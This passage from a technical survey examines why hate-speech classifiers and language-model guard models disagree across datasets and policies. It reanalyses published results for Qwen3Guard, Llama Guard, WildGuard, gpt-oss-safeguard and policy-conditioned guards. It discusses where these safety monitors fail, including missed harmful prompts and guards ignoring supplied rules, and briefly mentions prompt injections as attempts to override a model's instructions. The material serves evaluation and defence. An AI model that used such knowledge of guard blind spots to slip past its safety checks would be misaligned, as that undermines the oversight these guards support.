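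A threshold on θ then defines what counts as hate. Sachdeva and colleagues arranged the scale in levels, from supportive comments through hostility, dehumanisation and violence to genocide. A threshold just above neutral counts insults as hate, and one above hostility excludes most of them. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, give this choice of threshold as a main advantage over binary classification. A platform could hide comments above one threshold and delete those above a higher one, and could later move either threshold without new labels.

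Grading comments on a single scale of hatefulness works as long as definitions differ only in strictness. Any two thresholds on one scale produce nested sets, because every comment above the higher threshold is also above the lower one. Suppose a harsh insult to men scores 2 and a mild stereotype about immigrants scores 1. Waseem and Hovy's criteria include the stereotype and exclude the insult, but any threshold low enough to include the stereotype also includes the insult. The scale therefore cannot reproduce their definition, however precisely it measures hatefulness.

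The corpus also records which groups each comment targets, so users could combine the threshold with a rule that excludes comments targeting dominant groups. That would fix this example, but the rule comes from a written definition, not from the scale.

The correction for annotators has a similar limit. It gives each annotator a single α, so it cannot represent someone who is strict about swearing but lenient about racism, the pattern found among conservatives in the experiment on attitudes.

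### Ten questions and a decision tree

*xList-Hate* has a language model answer ten yes-or-no questions about a text, each in a separate prompt. The questions include whether the text targets a protected characteristic, uses a slur, dehumanises the target, threatens harm, or endorses the hateful message instead of quoting it. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no branches, then uses the individual answers to produce a score instead of adding them up. Only the tree learns from a dataset's labels, so adapting it to new labels takes almost no computation.

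The researchers compared this checklist with ordinary fine-tuning of the same language models. They measured AUC, the chance that a random hateful text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing. AUC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, so these results leave out prior shift. "Other" is the average over four datasets not used for training:

| Model and training data | Checklist, own | Checklist, other | Fine-tuned, own | Fine-tuned, other |
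|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 24B, HateXplain | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 24B, Stormfront | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Measuring Hate Speech | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 27B, HateXplain | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Stormfront | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The researchers stress that the checklist keeps a larger share of its original score, but that is partly because it starts lower. Across all eight language models and three training sets, fine-tuning had the higher AUC on other datasets in 16 of 24 cases. The checklist's biggest win was with Mistral 24B on HateXplain. The fine-tuned model in that case did far worse than a smaller Mistral model trained on the same data (0.86), so its training run may have gone wrong.

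Adapting the tree to the dataset also helps only a little. On HateXplain, Mistral's checklist averaged 0.80 with trees fitted to the other two training sets and 0.83 with a tree fitted to HateXplain, while the fine-tuned model reached 0.92. HateXplain's labels must follow patterns that the ten answers do not capture, which could be finer points of its definition or accidental clues.

The answers don't capture some differences between definitions. None of the questions covers whether the target is a dominant group, so an insult to men and the same insult to women can get ten identical answers, and then no tree can separate them. An eleventh question would solve that, but only for a difference that someone has already noticed. Each question also requires another call to the language model. Mistral 24B took about 1.2 seconds per text to answer all ten.

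### Generated training texts

In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated their training data. They described 2,285 imaginary speakers, partly by inferring personalities from hateful posts on 4chan. Eight language models then wrote short monologues in which each speaker expressed positive or negative views about each of 34 groups. Six automated judges labelled the 791,283 usable texts, and a text counted as hate if at least four labelled it hateful. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on 67,452 of the texts, which were nearly balanced across groups and half of which were hateful.

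Variety in the training data again mattered more than volume. DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, had an average F1 of 72.4% on four outside datasets when trained on 10,000 texts that one model had written about five groups. The average rose to 76.4% when eight models had written the 10,000 texts about the same five groups. Using the full training set added only about another point.

Here are the full results for hateful texts, compared with the pooled classifier from Antypas and Camacho-Collados:

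| Test set | Original labels | DeBERTa trained on PersonaHate | Pooled classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | hateful / offensive / normal | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Davidson | hate speech / offensive / neither | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | severity score | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| HateBenchSet (generated texts) | hate / not hate | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The pool included tweets from the first three datasets, so coming close on two of them is impressive for a classifier trained only on generated texts. HateBenchSet favours PersonaHate because both contain texts that language models wrote about the same 34 groups.

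But Zhang and colleagues removed every text labelled offensive from the tests, which left 5,593 of Davidson's 24,783 tweets and excluded the class on which definitions differ most. The scores show that the classifier can separate hate from harmless text, but not whether it can separate hate from other abuse. HateXplain isn't a fully independent test, because Zhang and colleagues chose the four-vote rule by comparing the judges' votes with its labels.

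That comparison shows how much the judges' definition differs from HateXplain's. Even without the offensive posts, the judges' combined votes had an F1 of only 0.82 against HateXplain's labels, so a classifier that copied the judges perfectly would also score 0.82.

Generated data is most useful for new topics. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on 540 labelled texts they had generated about subjects such as masks, vaccines and the war in Ukraine. The model's F1 on a separate set of posts about these subjects rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, without such training, found only 3% of the posts labelled as hate towards older people. The cause may be a difference in definition more than a lack of examples, because the question Zhang and colleagues asked their judges does not list age as a protected characteristic.

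### Effects on the three kinds of shift

| Repair | Covariate shift | Prior shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Reduced for texts like those in the pool | Replaced by the pool's base rate, which may not fit the new data | Averaged, with larger datasets counting for more |
| Relabelling | Unchanged, since the texts stay the same | Base rates change with the labels but still differ by source | Largely removed between the relabelled sources |
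| Labels from class names | Reduced if training uses unlabelled texts from the new dataset | Not addressed | Reduced for target groups; whether a text is hateful remains open |
| Severity scale | Unchanged | Adjustable through the threshold | Corrected for strictness only |
| Ten questions | Reduced if the language model can answer them for unfamiliar texts | Adjustable through the threshold | Corrected where a question covers the difference and the tree is refitted |
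| Generated texts | Reduced for the groups and topics requested | Base rate freely chosen | Replaced by the judges' definition |

A team that wants to use a classifier on a new platform therefore needs a small random sample of that platform's text, labelled under the team's own definition, whichever repair it chooses. The sample gives the base rate for setting the threshold. It also shows which kinds of text the team and the classifier label differently.

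## The same failure in guard models for language models

Developers use guard models to block harmful requests before a language model answers them, harmful answers before the user sees them, or both. Some also use a guard's classifications as a training signal. Most guards are fine-tuned language models, so they start with far more knowledge of language than the classifiers trained on tweets.

Guard models still do much worse on some datasets than on others. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) tested several guards on five benchmarks. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, had an F1 of 0.888 on prompts from the collection that also supplied its training data, but 0.652 on ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot. Google's ShieldGemma scored 0.512 on WildGuard's test set but 0.814 on a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the highest of any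 system tested.

### What a guard model judges

A tweet usually gets one label, but in a conversation either the prompt or the response can be harmful on its own. If a user asks for a phishing email and the model declines, only the prompt is harmful. A harmless question can also get a dangerous answer.

Benchmarks differ in what they label. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven of them into one test. Labels apply to question-answer pairs in BeaverTails, to prompts in WildGuard's data, and to statements about groups of people in ToxiGen. One of the seven, Ethics, labels descriptions of actions, for example by whether what a person did was wrong.

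Guards also mix up the prompt and the response. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that guards more often call a response harmful when the prompt is harmful, whatever the response contains. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared how Meta's Llama Guard 3 and a Qwen model judged the same 5,040 responses. Llama Guard flagged some refusals, including a refusal to help make a firearm untraceable, because they mentioned the dangerous topic. The Qwen model recognised these as refusals but flagged general explanations of lock-picking that Llama Guard let through. To avoid flagging refusals, *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) detects them separately and counts them all as safe.

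Guard models' harm categories are also much broader than those of social media datasets. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) lists nine: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, attempts to override the model's instructions. Hate speech is one item under "unethical acts", along with insults, threats, defamation and others. Many of the other categories concern what someone could do with the text, so polite instructions for making a drug can be harmful even though they contain nothing that a hate speech classifier would look for.

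A guard model misses the harms its policy leaves out. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and Hu found that it missed 50.2% of the harmful items, including most of those in BeaverTails. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%.

The political category, which covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures, is an even clearer case. On the Qwen Team's own test of Chinese prompts on these topics, the Qwen3Guard model with 4 billion parameters had an F1 of 0.88. Seven other guards scored between 0.06 and 0.48, below the 0.76 that flagging every prompt would have scored. The other guards probably have no comparable category, so their scores are weak evidence about how well they detect the harms in their own policies.

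### Qwen3Guard's controversial label

Most guards output "safe" or "unsafe". Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. The Qwen Team added it because guards and benchmarks follow conflicting policies.

It did not ask annotators which items were controversial. It had noticed that a guard becomes more permissive if its training data contains more safe examples, and used this effect to find borderline items:

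1. It divided the training data, about 1.2 million prompts and responses, into two halves.
2. On each half it trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe examples.
3. Each pair of models labelled the half it had not been trained on.
4. Where the verdicts of a pair conflicted, the item became "controversial".

A simple calculation shows which items this selects. Suppose one model sees twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones and the other sees the reverse. If a prompt would have odds o of being unsafe in balanced data, an ideal classifier trained on the first mix gives it odds of o/2, and one trained on the second gives it 2o. The verdicts conflict when o lies between 1/2 and 2, which means a probability between 33% and 67%. (The team chose the actual ratios by testing on validation data.)

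The "controversial" label therefore marks items close to the boundary of a single definition, the one behind the training labels, and isn't based on a direct comparison of policies. If another company's policy allows something that Qwen's clearly forbids, both models can call it unsafe, and it won't be labeled controversial. Like the threshold on a severity scale, the label can only make a definition stricter or looser.

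Users of Qwen3Guard decide whether to treat controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). These are the F1 scores of the 4-billion-parameter model on three sets of prompts:

| Version | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation set | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the controversial label | 0.711 | 0.702 | 0.861 |
| Controversial counts as unsafe | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.909 |
| Controversial counts as safe | 0.809 | 0.802 | 0.753 |

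The loose mode wins by 12 to 15 points on the first two benchmarks, and the strict mode wins by almost 16 on Aegis, a dataset from Nvidia. No single setting is best on all three. (The scores come from before a final clean-up of the training labels, which left the pattern unchanged.)

The scores also limit how each benchmark can have labelled the controversial prompts. Let p be the share of them with the label "unsafe". Moving from loose to strict mode adds all of them to the flagged prompts, and the new F1 is a weighted average:

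F1(strict) = (1 − w) × F1(loose) + w × 2p

Here w is the number of controversial prompts divided by the sum of the prompts flagged in strict mode and the prompts labelled unsafe. On Aegis, F1 rises from 0.753 to 0.909, so 2p must be above 0.909 and p above 45%. On ToxicChat, F1 falls to 0.662, so p must be below 33%, and on OpenAI's set p must be below 34%.

The Qwen Team attributes the difference to a stricter policy in Aegis. That is plausible, but the controversial prompts in Aegis may also be more harmful than those in ToxicChat. Settling this would require relabelling prompts from one benchmark under the rules of the other.

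### What the headline averages leave out

For its headline results, the Qwen Team used whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark, as it notes below its tables. The choice matters a great deal for prompts and hardly at all for responses. These are average F1 scores on the English benchmarks, seven for prompts and seven for responses:

| Guard | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, better mode for each benchmark | 0.893 | 0.837 |
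| Qwen3Guard 4B, always strict | 0.856 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, always loose | 0.862 | 0.818 |
| Best rival | 0.870 (PolyGuard) | 0.799 (WildGuard) |

With a fixed mode, Qwen3Guard still leads on responses but falls behind PolyGuard on prompts. The same is true of the 8-billion-parameter version, which averages 0.900 on prompts with the better mode chosen each time and about 0.86 with either mode alone.

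A company that knows its own policy can choose the mode that suits it, which the rival guards do not allow. But the team chose the modes after seeing the scores. To make the same choice, a company would need its own labelled examples, and with those it could also adjust the threshold of many other guards.

The choice of mode can also change the ranking in other researchers' tables. Zaratiana and colleagues used only the strict scores of the 8-billion-parameter version, which came second to PolyGuard on five prompt benchmarks, scoring 0.887 against PolyGuard's 0.894. It would have come first, with 0.912, if they had used the better mode for each benchmark.

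Their own guard shows a similar trade-off. They added a rule that flags a prompt if the guard finds any harm category, even when its main verdict is "safe". F1 rose by 3.2 points on HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts, and fell by 4.0 points on OpenAI's set.

### Why prompts cause more disagreement

The Qwen Team suggests that benchmarks reflect two attitudes to risk. Annotators for some benchmarks label a borderline prompt safe because they rely on the language model to answer it safely, while annotators for others label it unsafe because the answer might be harmful. For example, the first group would label a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix as safe, and the second might not. Once there is a response, annotators no longer have to guess what the model will do, so they have less to disagree about.

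The scores fit this hypothesis. On the response benchmarks, the same model's strict and loose scores differ by at most 7 points, compared with up to 16 on prompts.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how well a prompt's label predicts the response to it. They gave about 6,000 prompts from four public sources to seven open models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judged whether each of the 41,944 responses complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 responses, it agreed with one human annotator 95% of the time and with another 93% of the time.

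The original prompt labels agreed with the response labels in only 50.46% of cases, with a kappa of 0.06. This low agreement mostly reflects different base rates, since about 53% of the prompts are labeled "malicious" but only 3.66% of the responses are harmful. Even if every harmful response had followed a malicious prompt, agreement could not have exceeded about 51%. The published figures imply that about 97% of harmful responses did follow one. When used to label responses, the prompt label fails by flagging harmless ones, since at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were harmless.

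The outcome also depends on the model. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful response to 509 of the prompts. Of these, 159 got a harmful response from exactly one model, and only 18 got one from all seven. If a benchmark gives each prompt a single label, its labels can't all be correct for all seven models.

The prompt labels also combine two definitions. Of the 3,178 malicious prompts, 520 are requests for something harmful. The other 84% are prompt injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions and don't have to include a harmful request. Harmless responses to injections are expected, so the study probably overstates how often a harmful request gets a safe answer.

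Mishra and colleagues also tested existing guards on their new labels. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. Random scores would get about 0.04. WildGuard scored 0.04 when it saw only the prompt and 0.62 when it also saw the response. Adding the response raised Llama Guard 3 from 0.04 to only 0.25, but it reached 0.89 after fine-tuning on the new data. As with the OLID classifier's training on MLMA, this gain doesn't show that a different definition was the main problem.

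### Seven moderation systems on the same sentences

Benchmarks differ in their texts as well as their labels. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, removed the difference in texts by giving the same sentences to seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

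They generated more than 1.3 million sentences from templates. A typical hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, insulted the group and sometimes called for action against it. Other sentences were positive or neutral. The researchers gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see which definition each model would apply by default.

Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.94 and OpenAI's 0.42. For sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97.

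These scores are hard to compare directly because Perspective rates toxicity, the two moderation services output a confidence, and the language models gave a rating when asked. OpenAI's service also appears to flag a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so if both gave a sentence 0.5, only OpenAI's would flag it.

The positive sentences are better evidence of different definitions, because the gaps between systems' scores are too large for cut-offs to explain. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. Claude scored sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude treats a slur as hateful by itself and OpenAI's service doesn't, and written definitions of hate speech differ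 on the same point.

Scores varied most for groups defined by education or by a shared interest, such as animal rights activists, and least for groups defined by sexual orientation, gender or race. Most definitions protect these last three kinds of group, so differences between lists of protected groups would produce this pattern. But the average scores for these three were also closer to the top of the scale, which left less room for them to vary.

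The sentences are artificial and the four language models date from 2024, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about current products on real posts. The experiment also has no ground-truth labels, so it can show that the systems apply different standards to the same text, but not which system matches a given policy.

### Relabelling WildGuardMix

Labels within a guard dataset can also be unstable. Ferrao and colleagues had six university students relabel prompts from WildGuardMix, WildGuard's dataset. The students saw only the prompt and received WildGuard's harm categories, so the written definition stayed largely the same.

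After the researchers reduced the students' four-point scale to two classes, the new labels matched the old ones for 72.5% of the prompts. Another 15.2% changed from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

The 27.5% figure comes from a sample of the hardest prompts, so it doesn't estimate how much of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. The researchers trained three classifiers on a tenth of the data, ran them on the rest, and kept only English prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 35% and 65%. After the students removed unusable prompts, 1,275 remained. About 70% of these were adversarial, for example with a harmful request hidden in a story. Labels changed from safe to harmful for 18.7% of the adversarial prompts and 7.0% of the others.

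The students did not agree with each other much more often. Their kappa was 0.55, which corresponds to agreement on about 78% of prompts if both answers are equally common. So most of the changed labels could come from prompts on which any two people might disagree. One prompt that a student considered completely harmful asked for an insult for someone with a hairy back.

Replacing the old labels with the new ones, while keeping everything else in the training unchanged, raised the average F1 on other benchmarks from 0.800 to 0.811. That is a small gain for changing more than a quarter of the training labels. The changes went in both directions, so they barely affected the base rate. A guard's performance on another benchmark seems to depend only a little on how its training data labels such difficult cases.

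### What fourteen guards missed

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 texts merged from four datasets in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They ranked the guards by recall because they considered missing harmful content worse than a false alarm. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter model had the highest recall, at 84%. Llama Guard 4 caught only 33% of the harmful texts and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 25%, and the researchers concluded that such guards are dangerously conservative about flagging content.

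Much of this depends on what the merged datasets count as unsafe:

| Source | Unsafe texts | Origin of the label | Recall, Llama Guard 4 | Recall, EthicalEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | Perspective score above 0.5 | 22% | 71% |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | Human annotators | 63% | 31% |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | All unsafe by design | 93% | 23% |
| HarmBench | 103 | All unsafe by design | 92% | 7% |

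RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe texts and all of the safe ones. Its labels come from Perspective, a toxicity classifier, so most of the benchmark measures whether a guard agrees with that classifier. About 85% of the texts Llama Guard missed come from this source. Llama Guard found only 12% of the texts in the category "profanity" but 81% of those in "violence". A guard whose policy allows swearing would miss most of the profanity texts by design.

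EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier, has almost the opposite pattern. It ranked eighth overall, four places above Llama Guard, even though it missed 93% of HarmBench. If each source counted equally, Llama Guard's average recall would be 68% and EthicalEye's 33%.

Harsh and colleagues tested whether their results depend on the Perspective cut-off. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 reduced the share of texts labelled unsafe from 91% to 24%. The leading guards kept their order by recall but not by F1. At 0.7, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.49, behind Llama Guard at 0.51. Even a fully stable ranking would still have depended on Perspective's definition of toxicity, because every cut-off is applied to its scores.

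Some labels may also depend on text that the guards were not given. The Perspective score averages the scores of a prompt and its continuation, and BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer, but the researchers report that they evaluated only prompts. If a guard passes a harmless question that has a harmful answer, the result could then count as a miss.

A program that flagged everything would come first in a ranking by recall, and its F1 of 0.71 would beat eight of the 14 guards. Qwen3Guard ranks first only if the texts it labels "controversial" count as unsafe. If they count as safe, its recall falls from 84% to 47%, which would put it tenth, while its precision rises from 69% to 89%.

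The misses on StrongREJECT and HarmBench are harder to attribute to definitions, because both consist of requests that a safe model should refuse. Gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives its policy as text, missed 17% of the requests in StrongREJECT and 19% of those in HarmBench. Qwen3Guard flagged every harmful prompt in HarmBench but missed 45% of those in StrongREJECT, where WildGuard and four other guards missed none.

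## Giving the classifier the definition in words

Most guard models learn one definition of harm in training and apply it to every text. Gpt-oss-safeguard is a policy-conditioned classifier, meaning it receives a written definition along with each text. Changing the definition should change how it classifies texts, without newly labeled data or retraining.

In principle, a policy-conditioned classifier can avoid errors that an ordinary classifier can't. In the earlier example with 1,000 posts, definitions A and B disagree about 120. An ordinary classifier gives each of these posts a single output, which must be wrong under one of the definitions, so it makes at least 120 errors across the two sets of labels. A policy-conditioned classifier could make none, because its output for a post can change with the definition.

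A company could also use one model under several sets of rules. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of X, which allows consensual adult content with a label, while some Reddit communities require posts suitable for a general audience. When the rules change, the company can rewrite the written definition instead of paying annotators to label data again.

This approach works only if the model applies the written policy it is given. Language models already have an idea of harm from their training, and it agrees with most policies about most texts. A good score under one ordinary policy therefore can't show whether the model used the policy or its own idea of harm. Better tests apply different policies to the same content.

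### Prompts with and without a definition

The researchers behind *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* combined 12 of its 14 elements into definitions, wording each element the same way every time. They left out examples and references to laws. They put these definitions into prompts for three small language models, which classified 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. About 68% of the texts were hateful. For comparison, they also tried each dataset's own definition and a prompt with no definition. These are the macro-F1 scores:

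| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best constructed definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Dynamically Generated | Llama 3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Dynamically Generated | Mistral | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Dynamically Generated | Flan-T5 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
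| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

In the first round of tests, the dataset's own definition was the best prompt for only one of the nine pairs, Llama 3 on the Dynamically Generated dataset. In the second round, a constructed definition with a list of protected characteristics beat it there too, by 0.4 points. Five of the nine pairs did better with no definition at all than with the dataset's own. (The last column flatters the constructed definitions, because it shows the best of 17 on the same test texts. Llama 3 may also have seen HateCheck in training.)

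Some of the differences in scores come from wording. The Measuring Hate Speech definition has the same elements as the basic constructed one, yet Llama 3 scored 3.5 points higher with it. Another definition changed the meaning by leaving out the requirement that hostility be motivated by a group's characteristics, which separates hate speech from other abuse. Yet Mistral scored slightly higher without that requirement on all three datasets.

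When a definition already mentioned implicit hate, adding an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions reduced Mistral's errors on harmless sentences that resemble hate from 28% to 26%. But Mistral also missed more of the hateful sentences in the harder categories, so the exception seems to have made it more lenient in general. Llama 3 misclassified 94% of the sentences that quote hate in order to oppose it.

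These are old, small models. In a test by Paschalides and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol classified HateCheck's sentences almost perfectly when the prompt included HateCheck's definition. Tests of newer models still need a comparison prompt without the definition, because a good score alone doesn't show whether the definition helped.

### Several policies at once

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard uses a more demanding measure, multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies together and classifies the text under each. Its answer counts as correct only if every verdict matches the reference label.

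OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored highest, at 52.2%. The gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% with 120 billion parameters and 43.6% with 20 billion, while the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was built from gpt-oss-120b, which scored 32.5%, so training it to reason from policies added 13.8 percentage points.

These figures are lower than the models' accuracy on each policy. If a test had five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to 86% accuracy on each policy (0.463^(1/5)), and the original model's 32.5% to 80%. On ToxicChat, where the models received a single short prompt, the larger model's F1 was 0.79, compared with 0.77 before the training and 0.81 for gpt-5-thinking.

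Multi-policy accuracy still doesn't show whether a model is applying the policy it was given or its own standards, which may happen to match. A model that applied conventional standards for violence, hate and other harms could get every verdict right if all the policies were conventional too. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle this either, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the supplied policy.

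### Deleting the violated rule

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) used a more direct test. It took conversations that break at least one rule in the accompanying policy from DynaBench, a benchmark whose policies have about 14 rules on average. It then deleted only the violated rule or rules, which changes the correct verdict from unsafe to safe.

Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen3-4B gave the correct "safe" verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply users' own rules, was correct in only 36%. It labeled the other conversations unsafe although no remaining rule was supposed to forbid them.

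When Li and colleagues deleted the entire policy, DynaGuard and both versions of Qwen3-4B labeled nearly everything safe. A list of rules therefore seems to prompt DynaGuard to look for violations, but its verdict often doesn't depend on which rules are on the list.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning is hard to interpret. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it found at most a third of the violations when given the full policy, and a model that rarely flags anything will also rarely flag a conversation after a rule is deleted. The comparison between Qwen3-4B with reasoning and DynaGuard is sounder. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B found about a sixth more violations than DynaGuard, so a tendency to flag less can't explain why it gave the correct verdict so much more often after the deletion. Some conversations may break a second rule that the annotators overlooked, but both models were tested on the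 same conversations.

The order of the rules also affected the verdicts. On another benchmark, GuardSet-X, reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%, while Qwen3-4B with reasoning stayed at about 77%.

Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model on constantly changing lists of rules and had it name the rules a conversation broke. It was right 72.2% of the time on a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B and 59.5% for the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard.

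### One image under opposite rules

Unusual policies are especially useful for testing because a model can't get them right by relying on ordinary ideas of harm. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people label the same images under five policies. The strictest bans even a picture of a kiss, while the most permissive allows almost anything. The share of images labeled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the policy. The researchers argue that guards trained under a single policy fit it so closely that they lose some of their ability to follow instructions.

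*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a score. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 265 images, each paired with an average of seven to eight different sets of rules. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied the rules to these facts. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity in an anatomy lesson that a family policy would block.

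The Policy Shift Score uses pairs in which the image and type of risk are the same but the correct verdicts are opposite. A pair counts only if the model gets both verdicts right. A model that ignores the policy and always gives an image the same verdict gets half of the verdicts right but scores 0. Random answers would score about 25, because both verdicts would be right a quarter of the time.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
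|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.21 | 4.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 0.59 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.71 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.77 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, a specialised guard model, had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never got both halves of a pair right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than random guessing, which suggests that its verdict often stayed the same when the rules changed. All three general-purpose commercial models have since been superseded, so the best current models may score higher.

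PolicyShiftGuard started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so the first and last rows show what training can do. Song and colleagues trained it on pairs consisting of the same image under a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe", one part of the training penalty is

max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)]).

The penalty disappears only when the blocking policy raises the score by at least the margin m. Features of the image alone can't produce this increase, because the image is the same on both sides of the comparison. Without the penalty, F1 fell from 0.77 to 0.59 with the same extra training examples.

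The method worked less well on new rules. On policies held out of training, PolicyShiftGuard gave the right verdict 70% of the time, compared with 78% for Gemini 3 Flash. But it did better than Gemini on the pairs from those policies, with a Policy Shift Score of 70.4 against 55.9.

### Stricter and looser versions of a policy

A smaller change keeps the categories of harm and adjusts only how severe content must be before the classifier flags it. For their benchmark FlexBench, Ding and colleagues had annotators sort prompts and responses into five levels, from benign to extreme. The strict policy allows only benign content, the moderate one also allows low-severity content, and the loose one allows everything below high severity.

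GPT-5 received a description of the policy in words. Qwen3Guard received none, but Ding and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each policy using other labelled examples. FlexGuard, their own guard, gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100 and also uses a different threshold for each policy. These are the F1 scores on prompts:

| Method | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, policy in the prompt | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
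| Qwen3Guard 8B, adjusted threshold | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| FlexGuard, adjusted threshold | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Flagging everything | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Ding and colleagues stress that Qwen3Guard's F1 drops by 16 points (19.2%) from strict to loose. But half of the benchmark is benign and the other four levels are equally common, so the share of unsafe prompts also falls, from 50% to 37.5% to 25%. A guard that finds 85% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 20% of the others would have an F1 of 0.83 when 50% of prompts are unsafe and 0.69 when 25% are. The falling share of unsafe prompts could therefore explain most of the drop.

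GPT-5's F1 was the same under the strict and loose policies, but the strict score looks worse once the base rate is taken into account. GPT-5 beat flagging everything by only 4 points under the strict policy, compared with 31 under the loose one. It may have left low-severity prompts unflagged despite the instructions, but F1 alone can't show whether it flagged too few prompts or too many.

Adjusting a numeric threshold worked better here than giving the definition in words, though the comparison favours FlexGuard. Its training scores came from a language model that used the benchmark's severity descriptions. The same model also seems to have drafted the benchmark's labels, since the scoring model and the drafting model had identical rates of agreement with human annotators, 69.9% on prompts and 63.2% on responses. A threshold, like Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, also can't add a protected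 group or an exception for medical images.

### Guards trained on other people's policies

Training on many policies might teach a guard to apply any policy, or only the kinds it has seen. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, trained guards on about 11,000 examples with policies of 1 to 100 rules. Most concern AI agents, which can send documents or change records as well as write text. In some pairs of examples the permissions change while the agent's actions stay the same, and in others the actions change. These are accuracies on their own test set, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench:

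| Model | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
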